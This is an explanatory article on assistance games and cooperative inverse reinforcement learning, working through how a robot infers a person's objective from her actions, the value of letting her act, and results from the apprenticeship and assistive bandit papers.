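# What human actions tell a robot in assistance games, and what is lost when the robot acts instead

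## How a robot learns an objective from what a person does

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward a goal that only the person knows. The machine, which the literature calls a robot even when it is only software, receives the same reward as the person but starts out unsure what that reward depends on. It learns this mainly by watching what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and the model is also called CIRL after that paper. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues) presented an earlier version, intended for uses such as organising office work and helping people with dementia.

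People are bad at writing down what they want a machine to do, which is the practical difficulty behind the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. One way around this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. But a machine that watched someone's mornings and simply adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game its goal is for her to have coffee. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a robot that has understood the morning routine should be making the coffee while the person washes her face.

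When the robot makes her coffee, it saves her the work but loses a chance to see which drink she would have chosen herself. If it wrongly believed she wanted coffee, it may continue to believe that.

### The game and one round of play

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of ingredients:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

A small cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates each symbol. A human and a robot prepare a meal together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato), and the robot does not know which.

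- S is the set of world states. Here a state records how much of each ingredient the two have prepared so far.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. Each can prepare one unit of any ingredient, or nothing.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that state s′ follows when the two act in state s.
- Θ is the set of possible objectives, here the two recipes. The true one, θ, does not change during the game, and only the human observes it.
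- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, the same number for both players: 1 if they complete the meal she wants and 0 otherwise.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior, the probability of each starting state and objective. Both players know it.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its face value.

Play begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀, and the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions, both receive the reward, each sees what the other did, and T produces the next state. The timing varies between papers. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first at each step and the robot sees her action before choosing its own. Either way, a solution is a pair of policies, one rule of behaviour for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected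 sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the objectives the human might have.

Because the human and the robot have the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the reward doesn't explicitly include teaching or learning. The robot's policy takes past states and actions as input, but not rewards, so a robot that helps make soup for someone who wanted a sandwich gets a reward of zero without observing it.

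### From one action to a new belief

The robot's belief b(θ) is a probability for each possible objective. Before play it equals the prior. When the human takes action a in state s, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(a | s, θ) ÷ Σ b(θ″) · P(a | s, θ″)

The sum runs over all objectives θ″ and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The work is done by P(a | s, θ), the probability that a person with objective θ would do what this person just did, and to fill it in the robot needs a model of people. Assuming that she always takes the best action is dangerous, since a single slip on her part would drive the probability of her true objective to zero. The usual choice is a noisily rational human, who picks better actions more often but not always. In its Boltzmann form the model is

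P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) ÷ Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to her, and Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward she can expect if she takes a now and carries on sensibly afterwards. The number β measures her rationality. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac spell out, when β approaches 0 she picks uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit she picks only among the best actions, with equal probability if several tie.

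There are two reasons to use this formula rather than another noisy one. First, it can be derived from a simple assumption. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) assume that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, then take the most random distribution consistent with that. A larger ε gives a smaller β. Second, the formula is the standard model of human choice outside robotics too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

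The denominator depends on an implicit assumption about what else she could have done. Jeon and colleagues point out that the robot often has to guess this set of options, and that a wrong guess can make its inference wrong. For example, if she makes tea when coffee is also available, she reveals that she prefers tea. But if the coffee tin is empty and the robot doesn't know it, the robot will draw the same conclusion even though her choice reveals nothing about which she prefers.

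With two candidate objectives, the update is easier to follow as odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods, P(a | s, θ₁) ÷ P(a | s, θ₂). Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remark that an action equally likely under both goals, which makes this ratio 1, leaves the prior unchanged. In the cooking game, the sandwich and the soup each need one unit of meat. If the human is equally likely to reach for the meat whichever dish she wants, the robot learns nothing about her goal from seeing her do it. It also learns nothing from any action by a person with β = 0.

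### The belief as the robot's memory

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that sees the state of the world, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the last state and action. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't see the state and receives observations instead. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a POMDP as the tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩, where Ω is the set of possible observations and O gives the probability of each observation after a given action and resulting state.

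Their example is a corridor of four squares with a goal in the third. The other three squares look alike, and the robot starts with a belief of one third on each of them. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and then sees that it is not at the goal. Bayes' rule updates the belief to 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares in order. The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the robot has computed it correctly, the record of earlier moves and observations adds nothing about where the robot is now.

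An assistance game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for the robot if the human follows a fixed rule that depends only on the state s and her objective θ. She then becomes part of the environment, the hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and her actions are the observations. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains its assistant on a problem of this kind. The problem is harder if the human also plans around what the robot will conclude, because there are then two decision-makers with different information, and the general version of that problem takes an extremely large amount of computation to solve. But in an assistance game, θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game therefore reduces to a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| states, and that some optimal pair of policies uses only the current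 state and the robot's belief.

The reduced problem still takes a lot of computation to solve. One "action" in it specifies the robot's move and what the human would do under every possible objective, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations. The cooking game has 4² × 4 = 64, and with ten recipes it would have over four million. Malik and colleagues remove the exponential factor by computing the human's best reply to each robot plan directly, so the search covers only the robot's four moves.

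Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. In an assistance game, the human's actions have both effects. When she adds a tomato, she brings the soup one step closer and gives the robot evidence that she wants soup. When the robot adds the tomato itself, the soup progresses just as much, but the robot learns nothing about what she wants, unlike the corridor robot, which could learn its location by moving.

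Fern and colleagues build this asymmetry into their update rule. The assistant multiplies its belief by the likelihood of each action the person takes, and leaves the belief unchanged after anything else. It may carry out several actions in a row, and the turn passes back to the person only when it selects a "noop", the action of doing nothing. Until then, it learns nothing about her goal, however much it gets done. The case is different when she could have stepped in but chose not to. Jeon and colleagues treat doing nothing as a choice with its own likelihood, so long as the person had an alternative. While Fern and colleagues' assistant is acting, she has no choice to make, so there is no likelihood to multiply by.

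### What an observation is worth

Whether the robot should give up a chance to help in order to watch depends on the value of information, the expected gain in reward from deciding after an observation instead of before it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the standard result, which I. J. Good proved in 1967 and Frank Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. Deciding now, the best the robot can do is

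max over actions of Σ b(θ) · U(action, θ)

and if it first makes an observation e, it can expect

Σ P(e) · [max over actions of Σ b(θ | e) · U(action, θ)].

The second figure is never smaller than the first, provided that the observation costs nothing and does not disturb the thing observed. The difference is the value of information, which is zero when every result would lead to the same decision. Decision analysts also measure this value as the most one should pay for the observation. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that the two measures can rank observations differently when the decision-maker cares about risk. They agree here because reward is counted linearly.

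When a robot learns by watching a person, however, she has to do the work. Suppose a robot serves one person a hot drink each morning. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to her preferring tea and 0.3 to her preferring coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot leaves the drink to her, she gets the one she likes and her choice reveals her taste, but her effort subtracts 0.4. The robot gets no feedback on drinks it makes itself.

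Over N mornings, a robot that takes over at once makes tea every day and expects a total of 0.7N. Its belief stays at 0.7 however large N is. A robot that hands back on the first morning only earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 that day and 1 on every morning after, for a total of N − 0.4. Taking over is better if there is only one morning, by 0.7 to 0.6. With two mornings, handing back first is better, by 1.6 to 1.4, and its lead grows by 0.3 with each additional morning. That 0.3 is the value of the information on each later morning, gained by giving up 0.1 on the first. Handing back later than the first morning leaves fewer mornings on which the robot can use what it learns. Handing back every day would earn only 0.6N, less than never handing back, because after the first morning she spends effort showing the robot what it already knows.

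In general, if the likelier drink has probability p and her effort reduces the reward by c, with c no greater than 1, handing back first is better when the number of mornings, N, is greater than c ÷ (1 − p). The surer the robot is, the more mornings it needs for handing back to be worthwhile. With c = 0.4, the threshold is 1.33 mornings at p = 0.7, 8 at p = 0.95, and 40 at p = 0.99.

Now suppose she is noisily rational and picks the drink she prefers only 90% of the time. In the Boltzmann formula, with rewards of 1 and 0, this means β = ln 9, or about 2.2. The prior odds of tea to coffee are 7 to 3. If she takes tea, the robot multiplies the odds by 9 to get 21 to 1, a probability of 0.955 that she prefers tea. If she takes coffee, it divides them by 9 to get 7 to 27, and the probability falls to 0.206. Either way, the robot should then serve whatever she picked, which will be right 90% of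 the time. The first morning, when she chooses for herself, is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the total over N mornings is 0.9N − 0.4.

| Mornings | Take over at once | Hand back once, she is always right | Hand back once, she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 8.6 |

Her mistakes push the break-even point to two mornings exactly, and handing back is strictly better only from the third. They also raise the possibility of a second look. If she took coffee on the first morning, watching again would lift the robot's expected accuracy on each later day from 0.794 to 0.9 and would cost 0.294 on the day itself, so it pays if at least three mornings follow. If she took tea, one more look cannot change the drink: a coffee on day two would cancel the tea on day one and put the robot back at 0.7, still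 serving tea. (It would then hold exactly the belief of a robot that had never watched, and with the same number of mornings left it should do exactly the same thing.)

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing her choice reduces the robot's uncertainty about her taste. It equals the entropy of the belief before the observation, −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), minus the average entropy afterwards. A 70/30 belief has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A choice that is always right removes all of it, and one that is right 90% of the time removes 0.46 bits on average. But an observation can reduce uncertainty without increasing the expected reward. If she picked the right drink only 65% of the time, seeing her take coffee would raise the robot's belief in coffee from 0.3 to 0.44, and the robot would make tea whichever drink she took. Her choice would still carry about 0.06 bits.

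### What the example takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell described CIRL to Filan as the simplest base case of an assistance game, and said that the real game involves many people, shifting goals and missing information on all sides. The drinks example is simpler still, partly because the person's taste never changes, so what the robot learns about it stays true. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, a new objective arises in each round, and only the human sees it.

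The person is also assumed to know her own preferences from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that her mistakes become negligible on average over time, it can in general recover her favourite action in each situation but nothing about how she ranks the others. The Boltzmann model permits stronger conclusions, but the paper notes that she would have to know the value of every option perfectly to make errors in exactly the Boltzmann proportions.

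Malik and colleagues deliberately don't let the person speak, to imitate the trouble people have in specifying what they want. Many real assistants, however, can ask questions. The household agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) estimates the value of a question by sampling possible preferences from its belief, predicting how a user with each of them would answer, and recalculating how well it expects to do under the updated belief. In the drinks example, if answering a question reduced the person's reward by 0.1 and revealed her preference, asking would beat guessing even on a single morning, 0.9 to 0.7.

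Complaints would change the result more than questions do. If she always complains about the wrong drink and never about the right one, and complaining doesn't reduce her reward, the robot can learn her taste by making tea on the first morning. It expects a reward of 0.7 that day and gets 1 a day from then on. Its expected total over N days is N − 0.3, which is more than the N − 0.4 from handing the choice back to her, for any N. So in this example, the robot has a reason to leave the choice to her only if she doesn't complain.

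## One demonstration before the robot works alone: the paperclip and staple game

In the drinks example, a person who complained would have kept teaching the robot after it took over. That can't happen in the apprenticeship game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse. The game is named after apprenticeship learning, the part of robotics in which a machine watches someone do a task and then does a similar one itself. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and gets no further evidence about what the human wants.

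The paperclip and staple game has two phases, with one action in each. A human and a robot are making office supplies. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends. The objective θ is a number between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

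The robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ). So making only staples is better if θ is below 4/9, and by symmetry making only paperclips is better if θ is above 5/9. Between those values, the split is best because her preference for one kind is too weak to make up for the ten fewer items.

### Why the robot acts on its average guess

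Theorem 2 of the paper states that in the deployment phase, the robot's best policy is the one that would be best if θ equaled the mean of its belief. In the paperclip and staple game, the expected value of making 90 staples is the average of 90(1 − θ) over the belief, which is 90 times one minus the average θ. If the robot has concluded that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely, it should act as if θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples, for an expected value of 75.

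The result also holds for long plans. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved the version on which it rests. Once a policy is fixed, its total discounted reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, and the weights depend only on how often and how soon the policy visits that state. They don't depend on the reward function. Averaging the policy's value over many possible reward functions therefore gives the same number as computing its value once, under the average reward function. (Strictly, it is the reward function that the robot should average. Averaging θ does the same job when reward is linear in θ, as it is here. There is no average of tea and coffee, but there is an average reward of 0.7 for serving tea.)

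This argument holds only if the robot's belief stays fixed while it works. If the robot could learn something partway through, its plan could depend on what it learned, and then the spread of the belief would matter as well as the mean. Compare a robot that is certain that θ = 0.5 with one that gives even odds to θ = 0 and θ = 1. Both beliefs have a mean of 0.5, so both robots make 50 paperclips and 50 staples and earn 50. The first robot can't do better. The second is working for someone who wants only staples or only paperclips, and 90 of the right kind would have been worth 90 to her. It makes a mixture that isn't the best choice in either case because it can no longer find out which she wants.

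### When she should make one of each

Suppose the human ignores the robot and makes the two items she values most. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She might make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this demonstration by expert, and most inverse reinforcement learning assumes it, exactly or with some noise added. A robot that expects it and sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

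A human who knows how the robot will react is really choosing between three totals:

- 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ)
- 51 of each, worth 51
- 92 paperclips, worth 92θ

She is indifferent between the first two when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The other threshold comes from 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. She should make one of each when θ is between these thresholds.

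At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples. Two staples would be worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. In response, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so she gains 4.1.

She signals in almost every case where doing so would improve the robot's choice. When θ is between 4/9 and 41/92 (0.4444 and 0.4457), the robot's best output is still 50 of each, but she would lose about 0.11 by making one of each herself, which is more than she would gain from the robot's better choice.

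This example proves Theorem 3 of the paper: in some apprenticeship games, demonstrating like an expert is not the human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations. Designing a robot around that assumption therefore gives people a reason to break it. In this example, the broken assumption does no harm. When the human makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot wrongly infers that θ is exactly 0.5. A pragmatic robot, which allows for the possibility that she is teaching, would infer a range from 41/92 to 51/92, but the mean of that range is also 0.5, so its output would be the same.

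### What her two items are worth

The paper doesn't give a figure for how much the information in her choice is worth, but it can be calculated from the paper's payoffs. The figures below are averages over all values of θ.

| | First two items | Robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot makes the first two items as well | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| She makes them, robot ignores what she made | 1.50 | 50.00 | 51.50 |
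| She makes what she likes best, robot learns from it | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.00 |
| She teaches as well as possible | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| Robot knows θ from the start | 1.50 | 67.78 | 69.28 |

When she makes her favourite item, each unit is worth the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages 0.75. Her two items are then worth 1.5 on average, and if the robot copies her, its 90 items are worth 67.5. A robot that ignores her has to rely on the mean of θ, which is 0.5, and gets 50. Her action therefore adds 1.5 through the items she makes, and the information it gives the robot adds another 17.5.

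The first row shows a variation of the game in which the robot takes her turn for her. It doesn't know which item she prefers, so the two items it makes for her are worth 1 on average, and it learns nothing about her preference before making its own items. Taking over would make sense only if making two items herself lowered her payoff by more than 18.

Deliberate teaching adds just 0.27 to the total. It changes her action only when θ lies between the two thresholds, which happens 11% of the time, and the gain there averages 2.5, with a peak of 5 at θ = 0.5. Teaching could not have added much, because even a robot that knew θ exactly would bring the total only to 69.28. Her natural choice carries exactly 1 bit of information, which raises the total by 17.5. Her teaching choice carries about 1.39 bits, and the 0.27 gain comes from the extra 0.39.

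Because her output matters so little, the two could use a perverse code in which she makes paperclips to ask for staples and staples to ask for paperclips. If both expected this, neither would gain by switching alone, and the total would be 68.28, about one unit below the best. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses a different example to prove that two policies can be best responses to each other without being the best pair. But if she used the perverse code and the robot read her choice the natural way, its output would be worth about 23 on average, less than half of what it would get by ignoring her.

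### Teaching a robot to find its way

For problems too large to solve by checking every policy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximate method of choosing an instructive demonstration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the world, with θ as the weights, and that the robot infers θ by looking for weights that would lead a person to produce the feature totals it observed. Out of all the paths τ that she could demonstrate, the human takes the one that maximises

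φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, so the first term is the reward she collects along the way. φ_θ is the feature totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her objective. The second term penalises a path that would be misleading evidence about θ, and η sets how much reward she will give up to avoid that. Ideally the penalty would be the regret the robot ends up with, but calculating that for each path takes a lot of computation, so the second term uses the squared distance between φ(τ) and φ_θ instead.

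The researchers tested the method on a grid map with simulated humans. Each feature measures how close a cell is to one of several known points, and the weights θ determine how good or bad it is to be near each point. The human starts in the middle of the map and steers for the first half of the time. The robot then starts from a random cell and steers for the second half. The researchers sampled 500 sets of weights and compared expert and instructive demonstrations on the same weights, in versions with 3 and 10 features.

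They used three measures of error. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew θ. The second measure, the KL divergence, compares the paths that the inferred weights would produce with the paths that the true weights would produce. The third is the distance between the inferred and the true weights. The thesis gives the averages:

| | Regret | KL divergence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
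| 3 features, expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 features, instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 features, expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 features, instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant. With ten features, they reduced regret by 73% but the distance by only 13%. The robot's estimate was still far off, but apparently not in the ways that most affected where it went.

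Teaching is more valuable when ordinary behaviour leaves out more of what the robot needs, which is why it helps so much here but added almost nothing in the office game. In one map shown in the paper, the expert goes directly to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. The instructive path also visits a second good area, which is useful to a robot that may start next to it. In the office game, the robot could already learn nearly everything it could use from her natural choice.

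### Whether real people teach

The simulated human knew exactly how the robot learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users of such systems would also adapt their demonstrations to help the robot learn, and there is some evidence that people do this. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016), 58 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles toward a goal. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. One group played only for their own points. The researchers told the other group that someone would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the watcher's points would count toward their bonus.

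The second group walked over several safe colours and looped back across them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group. Despite the detours, they won about as many points as the first group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching, recovered the true rewards more accurately from their paths than from the first group's.

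Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reanalysed the same data to check whether a model of teaching or a model of ordinary play better fitted each person. The teaching model fitted better for only 70% of the people who had been asked to teach. Some of the others may have been teaching in a way the model doesn't capture, but a designer shouldn't rely on people giving demonstrations as instructive as those in the simulation.

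### Why the robot should expect some mistakes

The robot also needs a value for β (λ in the 2016 paper), which is how rational it expects the human to be. In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β while the human kept giving instructive demonstrations, and found that regret was lowest at intermediate values.

With β set to 0, the robot learns nothing from the human's actions. At the other extreme, a robot that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many objectives that share the same best path. In the office game, it would expect two staples from someone with θ = 0.1 and from someone with θ = 0.4. If it used the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, it would expect two staples 61% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, so seeing two staples would shift its belief toward 0.1. On the grid, the formula gives the human more ways to communicate, since slightly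 different paths now indicate different weights.

In that experiment, the robot expected the person to be noisy. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that a person who really is noisy can be more informative than a perfectly rational one, provided that the robot has the right model of her. For example, suppose the first of two actions is better under every possible objective, but by an amount that depends on the objective. A perfectly rational person always picks the first, so the robot learns nothing about her objective. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time if it is better by half a unit and 88% if it is better by two, so the robot can infer how much she prefers it from how often she picks it.

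Estimating frequencies takes many observations, though, and an apprentice may get only one. In the drinks example, where the two objectives call for different actions, a single noisy choice carried about half as many bits as a reliable one. The benefit in Chan and colleagues' simulations also grew with the length of the demonstration. They found that a robot can do worse than if it had kept its prior when it treats a person with some other bias, such as short-sightedness, as merely noisy.

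### No second look

A bad inference of that kind is permanent in an apprenticeship game. If a human with θ = 0.49 makes two staples without thinking of the robot, the robot makes 90 staples and loses 4.1 compared with making 50 of each. Over a hundred production runs instead of one, it would lose 410, because nothing that happened during those runs would change its belief. The human can only prevent this beforehand, through her demonstration. More runs give her more reason to teach carefully, and the lower threshold on θ for making one of each moves from 41/92 toward 4/9, the point at which 50 of each becomes the robot's better output.

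In the office game, the one-demonstration limit does little harm if she uses the demonstration to teach, because the robot ends up within 0.01 of the best possible total. On the grid with ten features, average regret was still 4.3 after an instructive demonstration. Another demonstration might have reduced it, but the rules don't let the robot ask for one, or hand back control when it starts in a corner far from her path.

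## Acting or watching: the bandit game in which the robot can go first

In the apprenticeship game, the rules set the moment at which the robot takes over, and the human knows from the start what she wants. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a person who is still finding out what she likes. In one version of their game, the robot also decides in every round whether to act or to let her act. (Lawrence Chan is also the first author of *Human irrationality*.)

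In the paper's example, a robot helps someone organise her desk. She is still trying out arrangements, so today's may be an experiment, and the robot will infer the wrong objective if it takes it for her settled preference. It can do better by allowing for her learning, and can also show her an arrangement that would improve her posture and that she would never have tried alone.

### Only she sees the payouts

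A multi-armed bandit is the standard mathematical model of learning by trial and error, and its name comes from slot machines. There are N arms, and each pays a random reward whose average the player doesn't know. In each round she pulls one arm and sees what it pays. She has to divide her rounds between exploring, which means trying arms she knows little about, and exploiting, which means pulling the arm that has looked best so far. Her regret after T rounds is

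R(T) = Σ (μ* − μₐ₍ₜ₎)

where μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μₐ₍ₜ₎ is that of the arm pulled in round t. A strategy is consistent if its regret per round shrinks to zero in the long run. Total regret still grows, because no strategy can avoid regret that rises at least as fast as the logarithm of T on some bandits.

In the assistive bandit, the human sees the payout of every pull, including the robot's. The robot sees which arms she chooses but never sees a payout. The objective θ is now the list of payout distributions, which neither of them knows at the start, so the robot can't learn anything about the arms that she hasn't learned first. Her choices are also harder to interpret than in the earlier games, because they are now evidence about θ only indirectly, through what they reveal about the payouts she has seen so far.

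### Three ways to divide the choices

Chan and colleagues consider three modes of interaction:

| Mode | What happens in a round | When the robot sees her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | She asks for an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one | Every round, before it acts |
| Turn-taking | She and the robot pull arms alternately | Every second round |
| Pre-emptive | The robot either pulls an arm or lets her pull one | Only when it gives up its own pull |

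Most of the results concern interception, which resembles remote control of a robot that may override its operator. In this mode the robot sees the human's request whatever it then does, so it gives up nothing by watching and can never gain by not watching.

Turn-taking has a built-in disadvantage. The robot must act in early rounds, when it knows almost nothing, and the human must act in late rounds, when she may still pick the wrong arm by mistake even though the robot may already know the best one.

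In the pre-emptive mode, the robot faces the same choice as the drinks robot did each morning. It can act on what it already believes, or it can let the human choose and see what she picks, but then it has to accept her choice. Here, unlike in the drinks example, acting takes her no effort and she may not yet know which option is best.

### Explore, observe, then exploit

Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to play the robot's part and examined how they played. In the pre-emptive mode, they found three stages. The robot first pulls the arms evenly itself, so that the human gets a good estimate of each one's reward. It then lets her pull for a while and watches which arm she picks. For the remaining rounds, it pulls that arm itself.

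The drinks example shows why this order makes sense. Suppose the person has never tasted either drink, and she and the robot both think there is a 0.7 probability that tea is the one she likes. After one cup of either, she will know which she likes. As before, the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and making it herself subtracts 0.4.

- If the robot makes tea every day, it expects 0.7N over N mornings.
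- If it assumes that she knows her taste and hands back on the first morning, she makes tea, because tea is her best guess too. That morning is worth 0.3. The robot concludes that she likes tea and makes it from then on, for a total of 0.7N − 0.4.
- If it makes tea on the first morning, hands back on the second and then serves whatever she chose, it expects 0.7 + 0.6 + (N − 2), which is N − 0.7.

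Over ten mornings the totals are 7.0, 6.6 and 9.3. Handing back too early is worse than never handing back, because the robot gives up reward to observe only her guess. Making the first cup for her loses no information, since she had none to give, and lets her make an informed choice the next day.

If she had known her taste all along, the same first cup would have been a mistake. Handing back at once would have earned N − 0.4, so the delay would have lost 0.3 in reward. This is why the exploring stage disappears when Chan and colleagues train the robot with a simulated person who already knows the arms. The robot can't learn from its own random pulls because it can't see payouts, and the person has nothing left to learn from them, so they would only lose reward.

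Acting for the human saves her no effort in the paper's bandit game, so the robot must help in some other way. The simulated learner in this comparison is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, meaning she picks the arm with the best record nine times in ten and a random arm otherwise. Left alone, she may settle on the first arm that pays well and seldom test the others. The robot corrects this by spreading its pulls evenly across the arms. Later on, her random picks land on one of the three worse arms in 7.5% of rounds, and a robot that has identified the best arm avoids those losses by pulling it itself.

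### Why copying her favourite can fail

Helping someone who already knows the arms is easy when the robot can intercept her requests. It keeps a tally and always pulls the arm she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected regret then stays below a fixed number, however long the game lasts:

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) ÷ (√f* − √fᵢ)²

The sum runs over the worse arms, f* is how often she asks for the best arm, and fᵢ is how often she asks for arm i. If there are four arms and she picks one at random one time in ten and asks for the best arm the rest of the time, f* is 0.925 and each fᵢ is 0.025. If the average reward of each worse arm is 0.3 below that of the best arm, the robot should lose less than 1.4 in total over any number of rounds.

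The same tally can mislead the robot forever if the human is still learning (Proposition 4). The proof uses a bandit with one familiar arm, whose value she knows, and one new arm. She is greedy, so she always asks for the arm with the better record. Once she asks for the familiar arm and the robot pulls it, both of them stay with that arm. The pull gives her no information about the new arm, so she asks for the familiar one again, and each request adds to its lead in the tally.

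For example, let the familiar arm always pay 0.5, and let the new arm pay 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. She tries the new arm first. One time in five it pays nothing, and she asks for the familiar arm next. Each arm now has one request. If the robot breaks ties in favor of her latest request, they are stuck with the familiar arm and lose 0.3 a round from then on. The average loss per round therefore never falls below 0.06, and the pair is inconsistent.

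She would have got stuck without the robot too. The tally robot's mistake is to treat her requests as the opinion of someone who has tried every arm. The robot in Proposition 2 can help her. It pulls each arm on a fixed schedule, infinitely often but in a shrinking fraction of rounds, and follows the tally in all other rounds. For example, it could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the arms in rotation. After 10,000 rounds, it would have explored in 100 of them, or 1%. These pulls bring her average for the new arm up toward 0.8, she begins asking for it, and eventually it leads the tally.

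The proposition holds for any person whose most frequent request is the arm with the best record so far. She doesn't have to explore at all, because the scheduled pulls make up for it, and the tally filters out any random mistakes she makes. Consistency is a weak standard, though, because it concerns only the infinite long run. A pair could meet it after losing a great deal of reward.

### A poor player who is easy to help

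A person who is better at learning alone does not always do better with a robot's help. Proposition 5 shows this with a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, for bandits in which every pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The person asks for the same arm again if the last reward was 1, and otherwise switches to one of the others at random.

On her own, she does badly because she leaves even the best arm whenever it fails. If four arms give a reward with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, in the long run she spends 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of her rounds on them, in that order. Her average reward is 0.616 a round, which is 0.184 less than she would get from always choosing the best arm, and she never improves.

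But if the robot intercepts her requests, it can work out every payout she sees, because she asks for the arm it has just pulled if that arm paid 1 and for a different arm if it paid 0. The robot can then run the best known bandit strategy as if it saw the payouts itself. Her request for a bad arm does no harm because the robot doesn't have to carry it out. Chan and colleagues note that she could use her requests purely as a code, asking for one arm to report a payout of 1 and another to report 0.

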